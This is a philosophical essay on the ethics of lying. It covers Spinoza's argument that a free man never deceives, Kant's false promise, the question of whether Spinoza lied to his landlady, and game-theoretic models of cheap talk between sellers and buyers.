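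It is not entirely clear what the proposition forbids. The Latin for "deceitfully" is *dolo malo*, a legal term for the intention to commit fraud. John Bauer argued that Spinoza banned lying absolutely. Mahon (2013), in *Spinoza, Bad Faith, and Lying*, replies that the phrase might cover every insincere assertion or only those meant to deceive, and that the text does not settle which. He thinks the second reading is more likely, because the treachery in the note would normally require fooling somebody. In his example, a captured soldier gains his release by revealing his own side's battle plans, and his side will kill him if they learn he was captured. When they ask, denying it saves him only if they believe him. On this reading, the student who escapes punishment by telling the dean a lie that the dean sees through has not broken Spinoza's rule.

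Spinoza's proof also concerns agreements, whereas a seller who calls a faulty machine sound is making a factual claim. Bauer extends the proof to such cases by claiming that anyone who enters a conversation tacitly agrees to be sincere. Without some such assumption, the proof applies more clearly to a seller who breaks a contract than to one who lies about a fault.

### From one person to everyone

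The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, where Spinoza makes two different generalisations. One is from this person to everybody in the same situation. Egoists can accept this one, since rational egoism generalises in the same way.

The other step is from this situation to all situations, and it is much harder to justify. The man in the note is about to die. If reason advises him to break his word, it gives the same advice to anyone who is about to die and can save themselves in no other way. But Spinoza concludes that reason would be advising people to make only sham agreements. The plain-English version of the *Ethics* on the website Early Modern Texts makes this explicit, with reason recommending that men be deceitful "whenever they make agreements".

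The two policies would have very different results. Suppose one agreement in ten thousand puts somebody in mortal danger that only treachery can end, and everyone breaks those agreements and keeps the rest. People would then keep 99.99 per cent of their agreements and would have common laws in every ordinary sense. Many legal systems already release people from promises made under threat, and people in those systems still rely on contracts.

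Spinoza could reply that reason cannot advise exceptions. Steinberg explains in *Following a Recta Ratio Vivendi* that reason, for Spinoza, grasps the common properties of things and the necessary connections between them. It does not grasp particular things at particular times, so it could never advise a man to deceive *this* captor *tonight*. But the rule "break your word when nothing else will save your life" mentions no particular person or time. It is as general as "never break your word", so a requirement of generality gives no reason to prefer either rule.

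The argument might be stronger if it relied on the sixth step alone. When one person deceives another, they are at odds, which Spinoza thinks is bad for the deceiver too. That may well show that deceit always harms the deceiver in some way. But in proposition 65 Spinoza says that a person guided by reason chooses the lesser of two evils. A man whose life is in danger therefore has to compare the loss of harmony with the loss of his life, and Spinoza offers no argument that losing harmony is always worse.

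Proposition 59 adds to the difficulty, because Spinoza claims there that reason alone could lead us to any action that passion can. He gives the example of a man who clenches his fist and brings down his arm. Considered as a movement of the body, the blow is neither good nor bad, and it could come from anger or from a clear understanding of what to do. The same is presumably true of lying to a captor, so a frightened man and a perfectly rational one might say the same words. Spinoza could answer that deceit, unlike a movement of the arm, already includes the aim of opposing somebody. He would then have to show that it is never reasonable to have that aim, which is roughly what proposition 72 was supposed to prove.

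### The robber's promise

Seven years before the *Ethics* came out, Spinoza published a much more permissive view. In chapter 16 of his *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), he imagines that a robber forces him to promise to hand over his goods whenever the robber likes. Spinoza says he has the right to deceive the robber by pretending to agree. He adds that someone who sincerely promises to eat nothing for twenty days, and then realises that keeping the promise would do him great harm, may act as though he had never promised. Spinoza argues that an agreement is binding only while it is useful, and that it is foolish to expect others to keep one for ever unless breaking it would do them more harm than good.

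This is very close to the rule for a single lie, and the robber's victim is in much the same position as the traveller who hides money in his coat lining. But Spinoza thinks natural right extends exactly as far as power, so that big fish eat little ones by the highest natural right, and having a right to do something in this sense doesn't mean that one should do it. The appendix to Part IV of the *Ethics* likewise allows people to remove anything they judge to be bad in whatever way seems safest. One could therefore read the *Treatise* as describing what a victim is entitled to do, and proposition 72 as describing what a free man would do.

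That removes the formal contradiction, but the position is still awkward. Spinoza defends breaking the foolish vow as the lesser evil, and in the *Ethics* choosing the lesser evil is a rule of reason. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in chapter 16 reason also directs citizens to obey even quite irrational orders from the state, because disobedience would be worse. If reason can direct people to do something irrational in itself, it is hard to see why it could not direct them to lie to a robber.

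Perhaps proposition 72 is only about how free people treat one another. Spinoza did not think ordinary people could depend on each other's good sense. In the second note to proposition 37, he says that fear of a greater harm restrains people, so a society has to back its laws with threats. Hobbes thought the same. But in proposition 70, just two before the one about honesty, Spinoza advises a free man living among the ignorant to avoid their favours as far as he can, and to take care not to offend them when he declines. He had such people in mind when he wrote these pages, and could easily have excluded them from the rule about deceit if he had meant to.

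### Whether anyone can be a free man

In a 1990 essay named after proposition 72, Don Garrett treated the free man as an ideal that no human being reaches. He has good grounds for this, since Spinoza says that people are always subject to passions and that it is false to suppose anyone is born free. If no one can be a free man, a description of how a free man behaves need not be advice for us.

On this point, Steinberg observes that a perfect reasoner would not need to study for a logic exam, but most students would be foolish to follow that example. Spinoza reasons similarly about humility and repentance. He denies that they are virtues, because both are forms of sadness and a free man would have no use for them. Yet he thinks they do more good than harm among people who seldom live by reason, and that if we must sin, it is better to sin in that direction. A lie to a robber could be a useful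 failing of the same kind.

But in the note to proposition 72, Spinoza asks whether reason would urge a person in mortal danger to be treacherous, and answers that it would not. He doesn't limit the question to free men, so the victim who lies seems to be acting against reason, even though reason also requires him to choose the lesser evil.

Steinberg tries to resolve this conflict by distinguishing two senses of acting from reason. We can know through reason that a type of act, such as deceit, weakens people in itself. Judging whether a particular deceit is the lesser evil also takes experience and imagination. An act of an irrational type can therefore be rational in one's actual situation.

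Steinberg finds a similar division in Matthew Kisner's account of Spinoza's practical reasoning. Kisner observes that many of Spinoza's rules come down to "do what is good for you", which is too vague to guide anyone. He argues that reason supplies these general precepts, while people use everything else they know and feel to decide what to do. In *Love as the ground of benevolence*, Kisner (2011) adds that acting as though one were fully rational has limited value for someone who lacks a fully rational person's understanding. For instance, a fully rational rescuer would give no preference to his own wife, but such impartiality is probably unthinkable for real people, and Spinoza does not blame them for lacking it.

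These interpretations explain the robber case well, but they also make proposition 72 much less demanding. A seller would learn from it that deceit is a harmful kind of act, but would still have to consider the particular buyer and fault before deciding what to do. Someone who lies whenever it benefits them could agree with that.

Steven Nadler (2015), in *On Spinoza's ‘Free Man’*, argues that the free man has passions but consistently lives by reason despite them. On this view, real people can become free, and never deceiving anyone is a standard they could meet. But such a person might fall into the hands of a robber, so Nadler needs to explain how honesty could preserve a man's being when it gets him killed.

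Spinoza provides some material for an explanation, because he doesn't equate a thing's being with how long it lasts. He writes in the preface to Part IV that a thing is no more perfect for having existed longer. He also thinks a person can in some sense die without becoming a corpse, and mentions a Spanish poet who recovered from an illness but could not believe he had written his own plays. If a person's being consists in his power to understand and to act from his own nature, he might conceivably lose more of it by treachery than by dying.

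Still, a single lie to a robber seems unlikely to do that much damage. Spinoza himself says that nobody can desire to live well without also desiring to live. A lifetime of treachery might more plausibly destroy a person's rational nature, but the man in the note is considering only one act.

Soyarslan, in *Two Ethical Ideals in Spinoza’s Ethics*, rejects Nadler's premise, arguing that the free man is out of our reach and that Spinoza's "wise man" is a separate ideal. Nadler (2023), in *Spinoza on the Wise and the Free*, answers that the free person and the wise person are the same individual, a model people can approximate more or less closely. But someone who only approximates the model may still be like Steinberg's student, for whom copying a perfect reasoner would be a mistake.

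Nadler's interpretation fits Spinoza's uncompromising note better, while Garrett's fits his example of the robber. Neither offers much to an egoist who wants advice, because Nadler's requires a very unusual view of what survival is and Garrett's leaves open whether to lie.

### Kant's false promise

In the first section of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant asks whether a person in difficulty may make a promise without intending to keep it. He distinguishes whether such a promise would be prudent from whether it would be right.

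Kant's view of prudence is very close to that of the defenders of selective lying. He warns that a lie may cause more trouble than it removes, because losing other people's trust can do great harm and nobody can foresee all the consequences. It may therefore be wiser to make a habit of promising only what one means to do. But he admits that breaking this habit can sometimes bring a large gain, although keeping to it is safer. He also thinks that being honest for fear of the consequences is quite different from being honest out of duty.

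Kant tests whether the promise would be right by asking whether the person could will that everyone act on the same maxim, or personal principle of action. The second section gives the example of a man who needs money. He knows that nobody will lend it to him unless he promises to repay it, and that he will never be able to. Kant grants that borrowing on a false promise may be compatible with the man's whole future welfare. He then imagines a universal law under which anyone who believes himself in need can promise whatever he likes, with no intention of keeping his word. Nobody would believe such promises, and people would laugh at them as empty pretence.

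Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in this imagined world. Christine Korsgaard, in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985), compares several answers. One is that promising would no longer exist, so a false promise would be logically impossible. Korsgaard prefers another, that the maxim would defeat its own purpose. The man makes the false promise to get money, but it would not get him any if everyone in need did the same. He therefore cannot will both the maxim and its universal adoption without frustrating his own aim. His method works only because other people do not use it. The seller of the faulty machine depends on other sellers' honesty in the same way.

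Spinoza's proof looks like an early version of this argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but Spinoza and Kant object to deceit for different reasons. Spinoza thinks general deceit would be bad for people because they need one another's agreement. Kant objects to a conflict within the borrower's own will, and his objection would stand even if the false promise only benefited the borrower. Kisner similarly observes that Kant's moral laws take no account of self-interest, whereas for Spinoza moral motivation is self-interest.

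Kant's test also depends on how the borrower describes what he is doing. Suppose a hundred people each borrow 100, and only the five who can't repay lie. Ignoring the lender's profit, the other ninety-five must each pay back about 105.26 to cover the losses. They may find that a nuisance, but the loans continue and the five still get their money. Their maxim, "make a false promise when I need money and cannot repay", would therefore seem to survive universal adoption if few enough people meet its condition. If sixty of the hundred could not repay, the other forty would each have to pay back 250, and lending would probably stop. It would be strange if the wrongness of a false promise depended on how many other people are insolvent.

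In a later essay, *The Right to Lie* (1986), Korsgaard found a different gap. Kant claimed in 1797 that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Korsgaard observes that a murderer who conceals his purpose assumes that the person at the door does not know he is a murderer. He would therefore believe the answer even if everyone lied to murderers, so the maxim of lying to him passes the test of universal law.

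She thinks Kant's stricter conclusion comes from another of his principles, that people must never treat humanity merely as a means. A lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing, because he doesn't know the promise is false, and anyone who is being deceived is in the same position. The principle therefore applies to every deception, however rare and whoever the victim. But it will not persuade an egoist, who never thought he needed the lender's agreement.

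### General reasons and personal aims

Spinoza and Kant both rely on the thought that if something is a reason for one person, it must be a reason for everyone. The egoist's reply, which Gauthier gives in *The Incompleat Egoist*, is that reasons can be general and still be relative to the person who has them. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- Everyone has reason to promote the seller's advantage.
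- Everyone has reason to promote their own advantage.

An egoist seller believes only the second. It is general, since it applies to the buyer as much as to the seller, but it gives them different aims. Two people bidding for the same painting can each have good reason to try to win it without having to want the other to win. An adviser could tell both of them to bid without contradicting himself.

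The same holds for "deceive when it serves you". If the seller has reason to hide a fault, then the buyer would have the same reason in the seller's place. It doesn't follow that the seller should welcome being deceived, or that the buyer should help him. (Brian Medlin's argument that an egoist cannot consistently *state* this advice raises a separate problem.)

The condition "when it serves you" also makes the advice depend on what others do. If so many people lied that nobody believed anyone, lying would no longer serve the liar, and the principle would stop recommending it. Everyone could therefore follow the principle without its ever requiring them to do something useless. They might all end up poorer, as Gauthier's two farmers do when each harvests alone. That is a serious drawback for egoists, but it is not a contradiction.

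This reply is weaker against Kant than it may seem. Kant had already granted that a false promise might suit a man's interests, so he need not accuse the borrower of reasoning badly as an egoist. He claims that rational beings are also subject to a law that does not depend on what they want, and an egoist cannot refute this by showing that his own principle is coherent. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard goes further, arguing that reasons are public by nature, so that nothing can be a reason for one person without having some claim on others. If she is right, purely egoistic reasons do not exist, but philosophers still disagree about whether her argument shows an egoist why he should accept that. Kant's own argument leaves open whether a particular lie would be to someone's advantage.

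The reply is much more damaging to Spinoza, who recognises no law apart from each person's striving to preserve their own being. If treachery would preserve a man's being, Spinoza's own principle gives him a reason to be treacherous, and one can give everyone in his position the same advice without absurdity. Spinoza can answer only by denying that treachery would serve the man.

Spinoza can make a good case for this where both people want what he thinks they should want. If two people care above all about understanding, each gains when the other understands more. They could both accept the advice to deceive when it serves them and never have occasion to follow it. But only one of the seller and the tourist can have the extra 80. Spinoza would tell the seller that he is wrong about what is good for him. That may be true, but the argument then rests on Spinoza's theory of the good, and the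 point about generality adds nothing. It is harder to tell the robber's victim that he is wrong to want to live, since the victim must be alive to learn anything more about God or nature.

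## Did Spinoza lie to his landlady?

Spinoza argued that a free man never acts deceitfully, but something he said in his last years looks like a deception. His landlady in The Hague asked him whether he believed she could be saved in her religion. He told her that her religion was "a good one" and that she didn't need to seek another. She could be sure of being saved in it, he said, as long as she applied herself to piety and lived a peaceable and quiet life.

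Spinoza's landlady was a Lutheran, and he rejected almost everything that Lutherans believe about salvation. In *Did Spinoza Lie to His Landlady?*, the philosopher J. Thomas Cook goes through Spinoza's answer to her phrase by phrase. Cook treats a lie as the explanation of last resort, but he ends up accepting it.

### How good the evidence is

The story comes from Spinoza's biographer Johannes Colerus, a Lutheran who became a pastor in The Hague in 1693, sixteen years after Spinoza's death. His congregation included Hendrik van der Spyck and his wife, who were Spinoza's landlords from 1671 until he died. Cook is confident that Colerus heard the story from Mrs Van der Spyck herself. Cook adds that Colerus cared about exact wording and had gone to great trouble to find the text of the ban by which the Amsterdam synagogue expelled Spinoza.

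Steenbakkers (2018), in *Our Knowledge of Spinoza's Life and Works*, also considers Colerus an honest chronicler, even though Colerus was hostile to Spinoza's views. But Colerus's informants were recalling events from about thirty years earlier, and had inevitably forgotten or confused some of them. Steenbakkers thinks another of Colerus's stories, that Spinoza had been fond of his Latin teacher's daughter, looks like romanticised gossip.

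The gist of Spinoza's reported answer is likely to be right. A Lutheran pastor and his parishioner might both have enjoyed a story in which a notorious atheist praised their church, but Lutherans teach that faith alone saves, so a Lutheran who made up the answer would probably have mentioned faith rather than a quiet life. Any argument based on a single word, though, depends on one woman's memory.

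### What she asked and what he believed

Cook starts with several reasons why Spinoza might have answered as he did. Spinoza may have believed what he said. He may have wanted to comfort her, or to avoid offending someone with power over him. Or he may have chosen words that were true as he meant them, knowing she would understand them differently.

Spinoza's praise of his landlady's religion is fairly easy to defend. He did not believe that Christ literally rose from the dead, and he thought sacraments contribute nothing to blessedness. But he judged a church by whether it made people peaceful and kind, and he had no reason to think the Lutherans worse at this than anyone else. He sometimes went to hear their pastor preach and thought highly of the sermons.

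Spinoza also said much the same to Albert Burgh, a former pupil who had become a Catholic. In a letter to Burgh late in 1675, he wrote that every church contains honourable people who worship God with justice and charity, and he named the Lutherans among his examples. He had no wish to flatter Burgh, and the rest of the letter is scathing about Burgh's new beliefs.

His assurance about salvation is much harder to defend. Mrs Van der Spyck presumably wanted to know whether God would spare her everlasting punishment. Spinoza did not believe in a God who judges people, or in an afterlife where they suffer. In Part V of the *Ethics* he says that something of the mind is eternal, but he ties memory to the living body, so what remains is not a person who could enjoy a reward. According to Steenbakkers, a monk told the Spanish Inquisition as early as 1659 that Spinoza thought the soul died with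 the body.

Cook points out that people who answer a question normally accept its assumptions. Someone who says yes when asked whether the present king of France is bald gives the impression that France has a king. By telling his landlady that she could be saved, Spinoza gave the impression that he believed in the kind of salvation she had in mind.

Part of the comfort she took from Spinoza's answer was justified. If nobody goes to hell, she was right not to fear it or change churches to escape it. But the answer misled her about heaven, and also about what Spinoza believed, which was what she had asked him.

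### Salvation through obedience

Spinoza used the word "salvation" in his own sense, to mean a peace of mind that comes from knowing and loving God, and he thought very few people achieved it. Mrs Van der Spyck was unlikely to be one of them. Cook observes that her church would have made it harder for her by teaching her false ideas about God.

But chapter 14 of Spinoza's *Theological-Political Treatise* offers an easier route. He argues that faith requires piety more than truth. A false belief is pious if it leads someone to obey God, and obeying God consists in justice and love of one's neighbour. He lists seven doctrines that people need to believe in order to obey. One is that all and only those who obey God in their way of life are saved. He says it makes no difference to faith whether the reward for goodness is natural or supernatural, and that people should interpret the doctrines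 in whatever way lets them accept them without hesitation.

Spinoza's answer to his landlady could almost be a summary of this chapter, including the condition about how she lived. The doctrine that the obedient are saved is also worded so that people with very different ideas of salvation can agree on it. She could take it to mean that they go to heaven, while he could take it to mean something that happens in this life.

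That defence requires Spinoza to have believed the doctrine. In chapter 15 he admits that reason cannot show whether obedience is enough for salvation. He thinks we can still accept the doctrine with "moral certainty", a confidence that falls short of proof, because the prophets taught it. He adds that it comforts people whose reason is weak, benefits the state and does no harm.

The political philosopher Leo Strauss, in *How to Study Spinoza's Theologico-Political Treatise*, read such passages as a disguise that was meant to soothe the pious and protect Spinoza, and that careful readers would see through. The list of seven doctrines gives this reading some support. The first doctrine is that God is supremely just and merciful, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Spinoza as saying elsewhere in the same book that such words describe human nature and do not apply to God at all.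 But Errol Harris, another commentator, thought Spinoza meant what he said about obedience.

Cook sides mostly with Strauss on this point. He argues that comfort and political benefit are reasons to want people to believe something, not evidence that it is true. The appeal to the prophets is better, and he reconstructs it as an inductive argument. If we could confirm ninety-nine of the prophets' moral teachings by reason, it would be sensible to trust the hundredth, that obedience brings salvation, even though we cannot check it the same way.

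He objects that Spinoza's agreement with the prophets does not show they were right to tell everyone to love their neighbours. More than half of the later propositions in Part IV of the *Ethics* depend on the claim that people, so far as they use reason, want only to understand. One of these propositions is that rational people want for others what they want for themselves, which is plausible only because people can share understanding without losing any. But the prophets also gave their advice to people who mainly wanted land and money, and Spinoza's reasons for it do not apply to them.

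This is a good objection to the doctrine, but Cook also suspects that Spinoza did not believe the doctrine either, since he can hardly have found such arguments convincing. That inference is much less secure, because Spinoza's proof that a free man never deceives is also weak, and its weakness is no reason to think he disbelieved the conclusion.

Even if Spinoza was sincere about obedience, that would not completely clear him. The *Treatise* excuses people who, like his landlady, hold false beliefs in good faith, but it does not follow that someone who knows better may encourage those beliefs. If the doctrine is correct, his assurance was true in his sense of "saved" but false in hers.

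### A smaller kind of salvation

Cook also considers whether Spinoza meant something more modest by "saved". In Spinoza's psychology, joy is an increase in a person's power to go on existing, and love is joy together with the idea of an outside cause. Fear and hatred reduce that power. A woman who loves God, treats people kindly and stays out of quarrels will therefore suffer less from fear and hatred, whereas looking for a better religion would probably unsettle her. In this sense she could be saved, and Spinoza could prove it from his own principles.

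Cook objects that this cannot be the salvation discussed in the *Treatise*, because Spinoza says there that nobody can prove that obedience leads to it. But Spinoza may have used the word differently with his landlady than in his book. Cook's more serious objection is that she was not asking about peace of mind. A dealer who called a machine with a failing motor "sound", privately meaning that its frame has no cracks, would still leave the customer with a failing motor.

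This is different from paltering, because a palterer's remark is true in the sense the listener gives it. A private meaning also doesn't stop a remark from being a lie if the accepted meaning of the words decides what counts as one. In a Lutheran household, "saved" meant saved from damnation and admitted to heaven. Cook says that Spinoza led his landlady to believe something he himself thought false, and "to that extent he lied". Strictly speaking, that only shows that he deceived her, and his remark was a lie because of what "saved" ordinarily meant.

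### Speaking to people in their own terms

Spinoza could have defended himself by saying that one has to talk to people in terms they understand. His early, unfinished *On the Improvement of the Understanding* (also known as the *Treatise on the Emendation of the Intellect*) includes this among some provisional rules for living. He resolves to speak in a way ordinary people can follow and to keep to any general custom that does not interfere with his purpose. He expects to gain considerably from them in return, and thinks they will listen more willingly to the truth.

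These are reasons why speaking this way is useful, but they do not make any particular statement true. The rule also does not clearly permit falsehoods. An astronomer can say that the sun rises at six and explain the earth's rotation to anyone who asks. Mrs Van der Spyck did ask, and there is no sign that Spinoza used her goodwill to teach her anything afterwards. The work is also weak evidence of how he behaved in the 1670s, since Steenbakkers thinks Spinoza wrote it before 1662 and finds no sign that he ever revised it.

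Cook finds a closer parallel in Spinoza's remarks about Christ in the *Theological-Political Treatise*. Spinoza held that Christ understood God's laws as eternal truths, and that if Christ ever presented them as commands, he did so because the people were ignorant and stubborn. Spinoza does not criticise Christ for this. In the same passage he writes that Christ was acting as God does, by adapting himself to people's mentality, although Spinoza's own God has no intentions and adapts to nobody. Cook concludes that Spinoza told his landlady a patronising but kind lie to encourage her in a life that was good for her, and that we should not condemn him for it.

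Cook doubts that Spinoza was afraid of his landlady, and the household seems to have been friendly. After a mob murdered the statesman Johan de Witt and his brother in 1672, Spinoza wanted to go to the scene that night with a placard calling the killers barbarians. According to Steenbakkers, his landlord, Hendrik van der Spyck, blocked the door to save his life. But Spinoza had reason to be careful, because his landlady might have told her neighbours what he said. Adriaan Koerbagh, who had visited Spinoza, was sentenced to ten years in prison for trying to publish a sacrilegious book, and died in 1669. Spinoza's signet ring carried the motto *Caute*, "cautiously". Both kindness and prudence were reasons to give the answer he did, so we cannot infer his motive from it.

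Spinoza knew how to withhold his opinions without misstating them. When the divinity student Johannes Casearius asked him for philosophy lessons, Spinoza taught him Descartes's views instead of his own, and a preface to the published version made clear that the book did not present Spinoza's own views. This was harder with his landlady. If he had changed the subject instead of answering her question about what he believed, she would probably have guessed that the answer was no.

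### What an observer can infer

When someone with firm principles says something that appears to break them, there are four likely explanations. The speaker may have lied, or may have meant the words in a special sense. The statement may have been a lapse that the speaker would also condemn. Or the observer may have misunderstood the principles, which allowed the statement. These explanations can overlap. Cook, for example, in effect thinks that Spinoza lied and that his principles allowed it.

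Words alone often don't show whether someone is lying. Spinoza might have given his landlady the same answer whether he was lying or using "saved" in his own sense, but a further question would have revealed more. Suppose the two explanations seem equally likely at first. If she had asked, "So I shall go to heaven?", a liar might have said yes 90 per cent of the time, and someone with a private meaning only 30 per cent of the time, because he would usually have explained himself. A yes would then raise the probability of a lie from 50 to 75 per cent.

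Nobody recorded such a question, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. A speaker's claim that he meant a word in a special sense is more believable if he used it that way before he needed an excuse, and in front of people who could challenge him. Spinoza had done so in the *Treatise*, which equates true salvation with peace of mind. Likewise, the dealer could show that he uses "sound" to mean only the frame in his own stock book, and that he accepts the word in that sense when he buys. But a special sense makes a statement honest only if the speaker expects the listener to understand it, and Spinoza can hardly have expected that of Mrs Van der Spyck.

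The best evidence of a lie would be a franker statement to somebody else. In his letter to Burgh, Spinoza ridicules the idea that God hands people over to the devil for eternal torture, and calls the fear of hell the only cause of superstition. He told both Burgh and his landlady that they could live well in any decent church, but as far as we know only Burgh heard what he thought of hell. This shows that he kept something from her, but he may have believed he was adapting his words to each listener rather than lying.

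A lapse is the least likely explanation. Spinoza's answer was composed and closely followed what he had already published, and he showed no sign of regret or of being pressured into saying something he otherwise would not have said.

How Spinoza judged deception by other people can help show whether we have misread his principles. He accepted that Christ had adapted the truth to his audience, and he thought that a robber's victim had a right to deceive the robber. He may therefore have seen nothing wrong with giving a well-meant answer to his landlady, who could not have followed the full explanation. The proof about the free man may forbid only fraud, in which case it does not count against this reading.

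The commentator Alexandre Matheron assumed that Spinoza forbade himself to lie and never said what he did not think. Every apparent lie must then have a hidden meaning, and Cook believes that Matheron could explain the promise of salvation only by crediting Spinoza with a belief in something like reincarnation. Strauss's method has the opposite fault, because a reader who expects deliberate contradictions can dismiss any inconvenient passage as a disguise. *How to Read Spinoza Without Pentimento* (Nusbaum, 2025) rejects the assumptions that Strauss used to justify his method. It is simpler to suppose that Spinoza knowingly misled his landlady and did not think his principles forbade it.

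## When a rational listener can be deceived

Spinoza's landlady seems to have had no reason to doubt him, but a buyer who knows that a seller cares only about money can work out as well as he can when a lie would pay. The chance that she believes him, *b*, depends on what she thinks a seller of this kind would say, although the rule for a single lie treated it as fixed. If she knows that he lies whenever it pays, *b* may be zero.

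Game theorists study the problem with models of a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who hears the sender's message and then decides what to do. They call the messages "cheap talk" if they are free to send and bind no one. They usually look for an equilibrium, in which the receiver knows how the sender chooses his messages, but not his private information, and revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule. For example, if a seller calls a machine sound, a buyer's confidence that it is sound should equal the proportion of sound machines among all those that sellers call sound.

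If every seller calls every machine sound, that is just the proportion of sound machines in the town, which she knew already.

### What the word "sound" can tell a buyer

Talk can still be informative between selfish people. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, with a demanding job and an easy one to fill. Rayco does not know how able its applicant, Sally, is. If the easy job would bore an able Sally and the demanding one would be too stressful for a less able Sally, she will tell the truth about her ability and Rayco will believe her, because misleading Rayco would put her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able regardless, and Rayco will learn nothing.

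Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. A seller's claim that "this machine is sound" is not self-signaling, because the seller wants the buyer to believe it whatever the machine's condition.

Some sellers, though, may be unable to bring themselves to lie. Suppose that half of all machines are sound, that a share *h* of sellers is always honest, and that the rest call every machine sound. Buyers cannot tell the two kinds of seller apart, and they buy only if they are at least 60 per cent confident that the machine works. Out of 100 machines, 50 are sound, and their owners all say so. Dishonest sellers also call 50 × (1 − *h*) of the faulty ones sound. A buyer who hears "sound" should therefore have a confidence of

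50 / [50 + 50 × (1 − *h*)] = 1/(2 − *h*)

Her confidence reaches 60 per cent when *h* is one third. If only 20 per cent of sellers are honest, her confidence is about 56 per cent and she does not buy, so lying earns nothing and honest sellers cannot sell their sound machines either. If 40 per cent are honest, her confidence is 62.5 per cent and she buys, so every lie works.

So the liar's profit depends on other people's sincerity, as it did for Kant's borrower. The example also shows what share of sellers must be honest for a lie to succeed. That share rises when buyers have more reason to be wary. If only 30 per cent of machines were sound, at least 71 per cent of sellers would have to be honest. If half were sound but buyers wanted to be 90 per cent confident, the honest share would have to be 89 per cent.

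Lies can harm truthful sellers instead of buyers. Suppose that a sound machine is worth 100, a faulty one is worth nothing, half of all machines are sound, and a third of sellers are honest. Competition among buyers pushes the price of machines called sound up to their average value, which is 60. A liar gets 60 for a worthless machine, while the owner of a sound machine gets 60 for something worth 100. Buyers as a group pay exactly what the machines are worth, so the liars' gains come from the sellers who truthfully call their machines sound.

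Lies can sometimes succeed even in a town where every seller is self-interested. A seller with a faulty machine can make 20 by admitting the fault, so he need not always say "sound". Suppose that two thirds of such sellers lie and the rest admit the fault. Buyers who hear "sound" are then 60 per cent confident that the machine is sound, which leaves them indifferent between buying and walking away. If one in five of them buys, a lie that brings 100 when it works earns 20 on average, the same as admitting the fault. No one can gain by behaving differently, so this is an equilibrium, and a fifth of the lies in it succeed.

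### Vague but truthful messages

Most speakers share some interests with their listeners. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much people can tell each other in such cases. Economists usually explain the result with a simple numerical example.

Suppose the seller rents out machines instead. A machine's condition is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the owner knows it. The customer wants to run the machine at an intensity equal to its condition. The owner earns more from heavy use but pays for breakdowns, so he wants her to run it 0.1 harder than that. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual intensity and the one they prefer.

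Exact figures are useless here. If customers believed them, the owner of a machine in condition 0.5 would say 0.6. If customers learned to subtract 0.1, he would say 0.7, and no correction would ever be large enough. Farrell and Rabin point out that talk doesn't have to be precise, so this doesn't show that talk is worthless.

Suppose owners say only "poor" or "good", and everyone takes "poor" to mean a condition below 0.3. A customer who hears "poor" will run the machine at 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "good" will run it at 0.65. The owner of a machine in condition 0.2 would like her to run it at 0.3. He truthfully says "poor", because "good" would make her run it at 0.65, which is much too hard even for him. He would like to exaggerate slightly, but with only two words he can't. The boundary falls at 0.3 because an owner whose machine is in exactly that condition would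 like an intensity of 0.4, halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, and so is indifferent between the two words.

More generally, let *a* be the amount by which the owner would like the customer to overestimate the machine. Each range must then be 4*a* longer than the one below it, so the language is most precise about bad machines. A language with *N* ranges is possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*a* is less than 1.

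| Desired overestimate (*a*) | Largest number of distinct messages |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

When only one message is possible, the customer learns nothing from it. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria of this kind exist under much more general assumptions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in their existence proof, so the theorem still holds.

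A self-interested owner therefore has a reason to tell a customer the truth, though not the whole truth, even if he will never see her again. His truthful words can still harm her. If the machine's condition is 0.31, he says "good" and she runs it at 0.65, but "poor" would have led her much closer to the right intensity. "Poor" would also have led her closer for any other condition between 0.3 and 0.4. She knows this will sometimes happen, but she does far better by listening to him than by ignoring him.

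The owner's ability to mislead her also hurts him. If customers always knew the exact condition, his average loss would be 0.01. With two words it is about 0.041, and if customers ignore him it is about 0.093. He would therefore be glad to give up the power to lie before he knows which machines he will rent out. Sobel notes that this holds for a whole class of such games. Gauthier's retiring farmer also loses by being unable to commit himself, but the owner is describing a machine and has made no promise.

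The same game has another equilibrium in which owners talk at random and customers ignore them, which gives owners no reason to talk any other way. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium like this. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling an absurd prediction when people share a language and have no motive to lie. They think people start with the ordinary meaning of what they hear and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

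### Saying what one intends to do

Promises and plans raise a further difficulty, because the speaker has not yet acted and what she says may change what she wants to do. Suppose two friends want to eat together, and one says she is going to a particular restaurant. If she thinks her friend believes her, she has good reason to go there. Farrell and Rabin call such a statement *self-committing*. It is also *self-signaling*, because she would not want her friend to go to that restaurant if she were going somewhere else.

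The retiring farmer's promise to help his neighbour has neither property, since he wants her to believe it whether or not he will keep it, and he will have no reason to keep it afterwards. She should therefore ignore it unless she can tell whether he is sincere, as Gauthier supposed.

In Farrell and Rabin's version of an example by the economist Robert Aumann, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. The statement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it, Artemis does best to keep her word and get 9 rather than 8. But it is not self-signaling, because Artemis would want Calliope to believe it even if she planned to hunt rabbits, since she would then get 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded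 that the statement conveys no information. Calliope also has reason for caution, since hunting stag is better for her only if the chance that Artemis does so is above seven eighths.

Joseph Farrell, by contrast, argued that people should believe self-committing statements (discussed in Lo 2007, *Language and Coordination Games*). He also thought the order of events matters. Aumann's reasoning is compelling if Artemis has already decided what to hunt when she speaks, because the only question left is what she would like Calliope to do. If she speaks first and decides afterwards, she will take into account that Calliope may have believed her.

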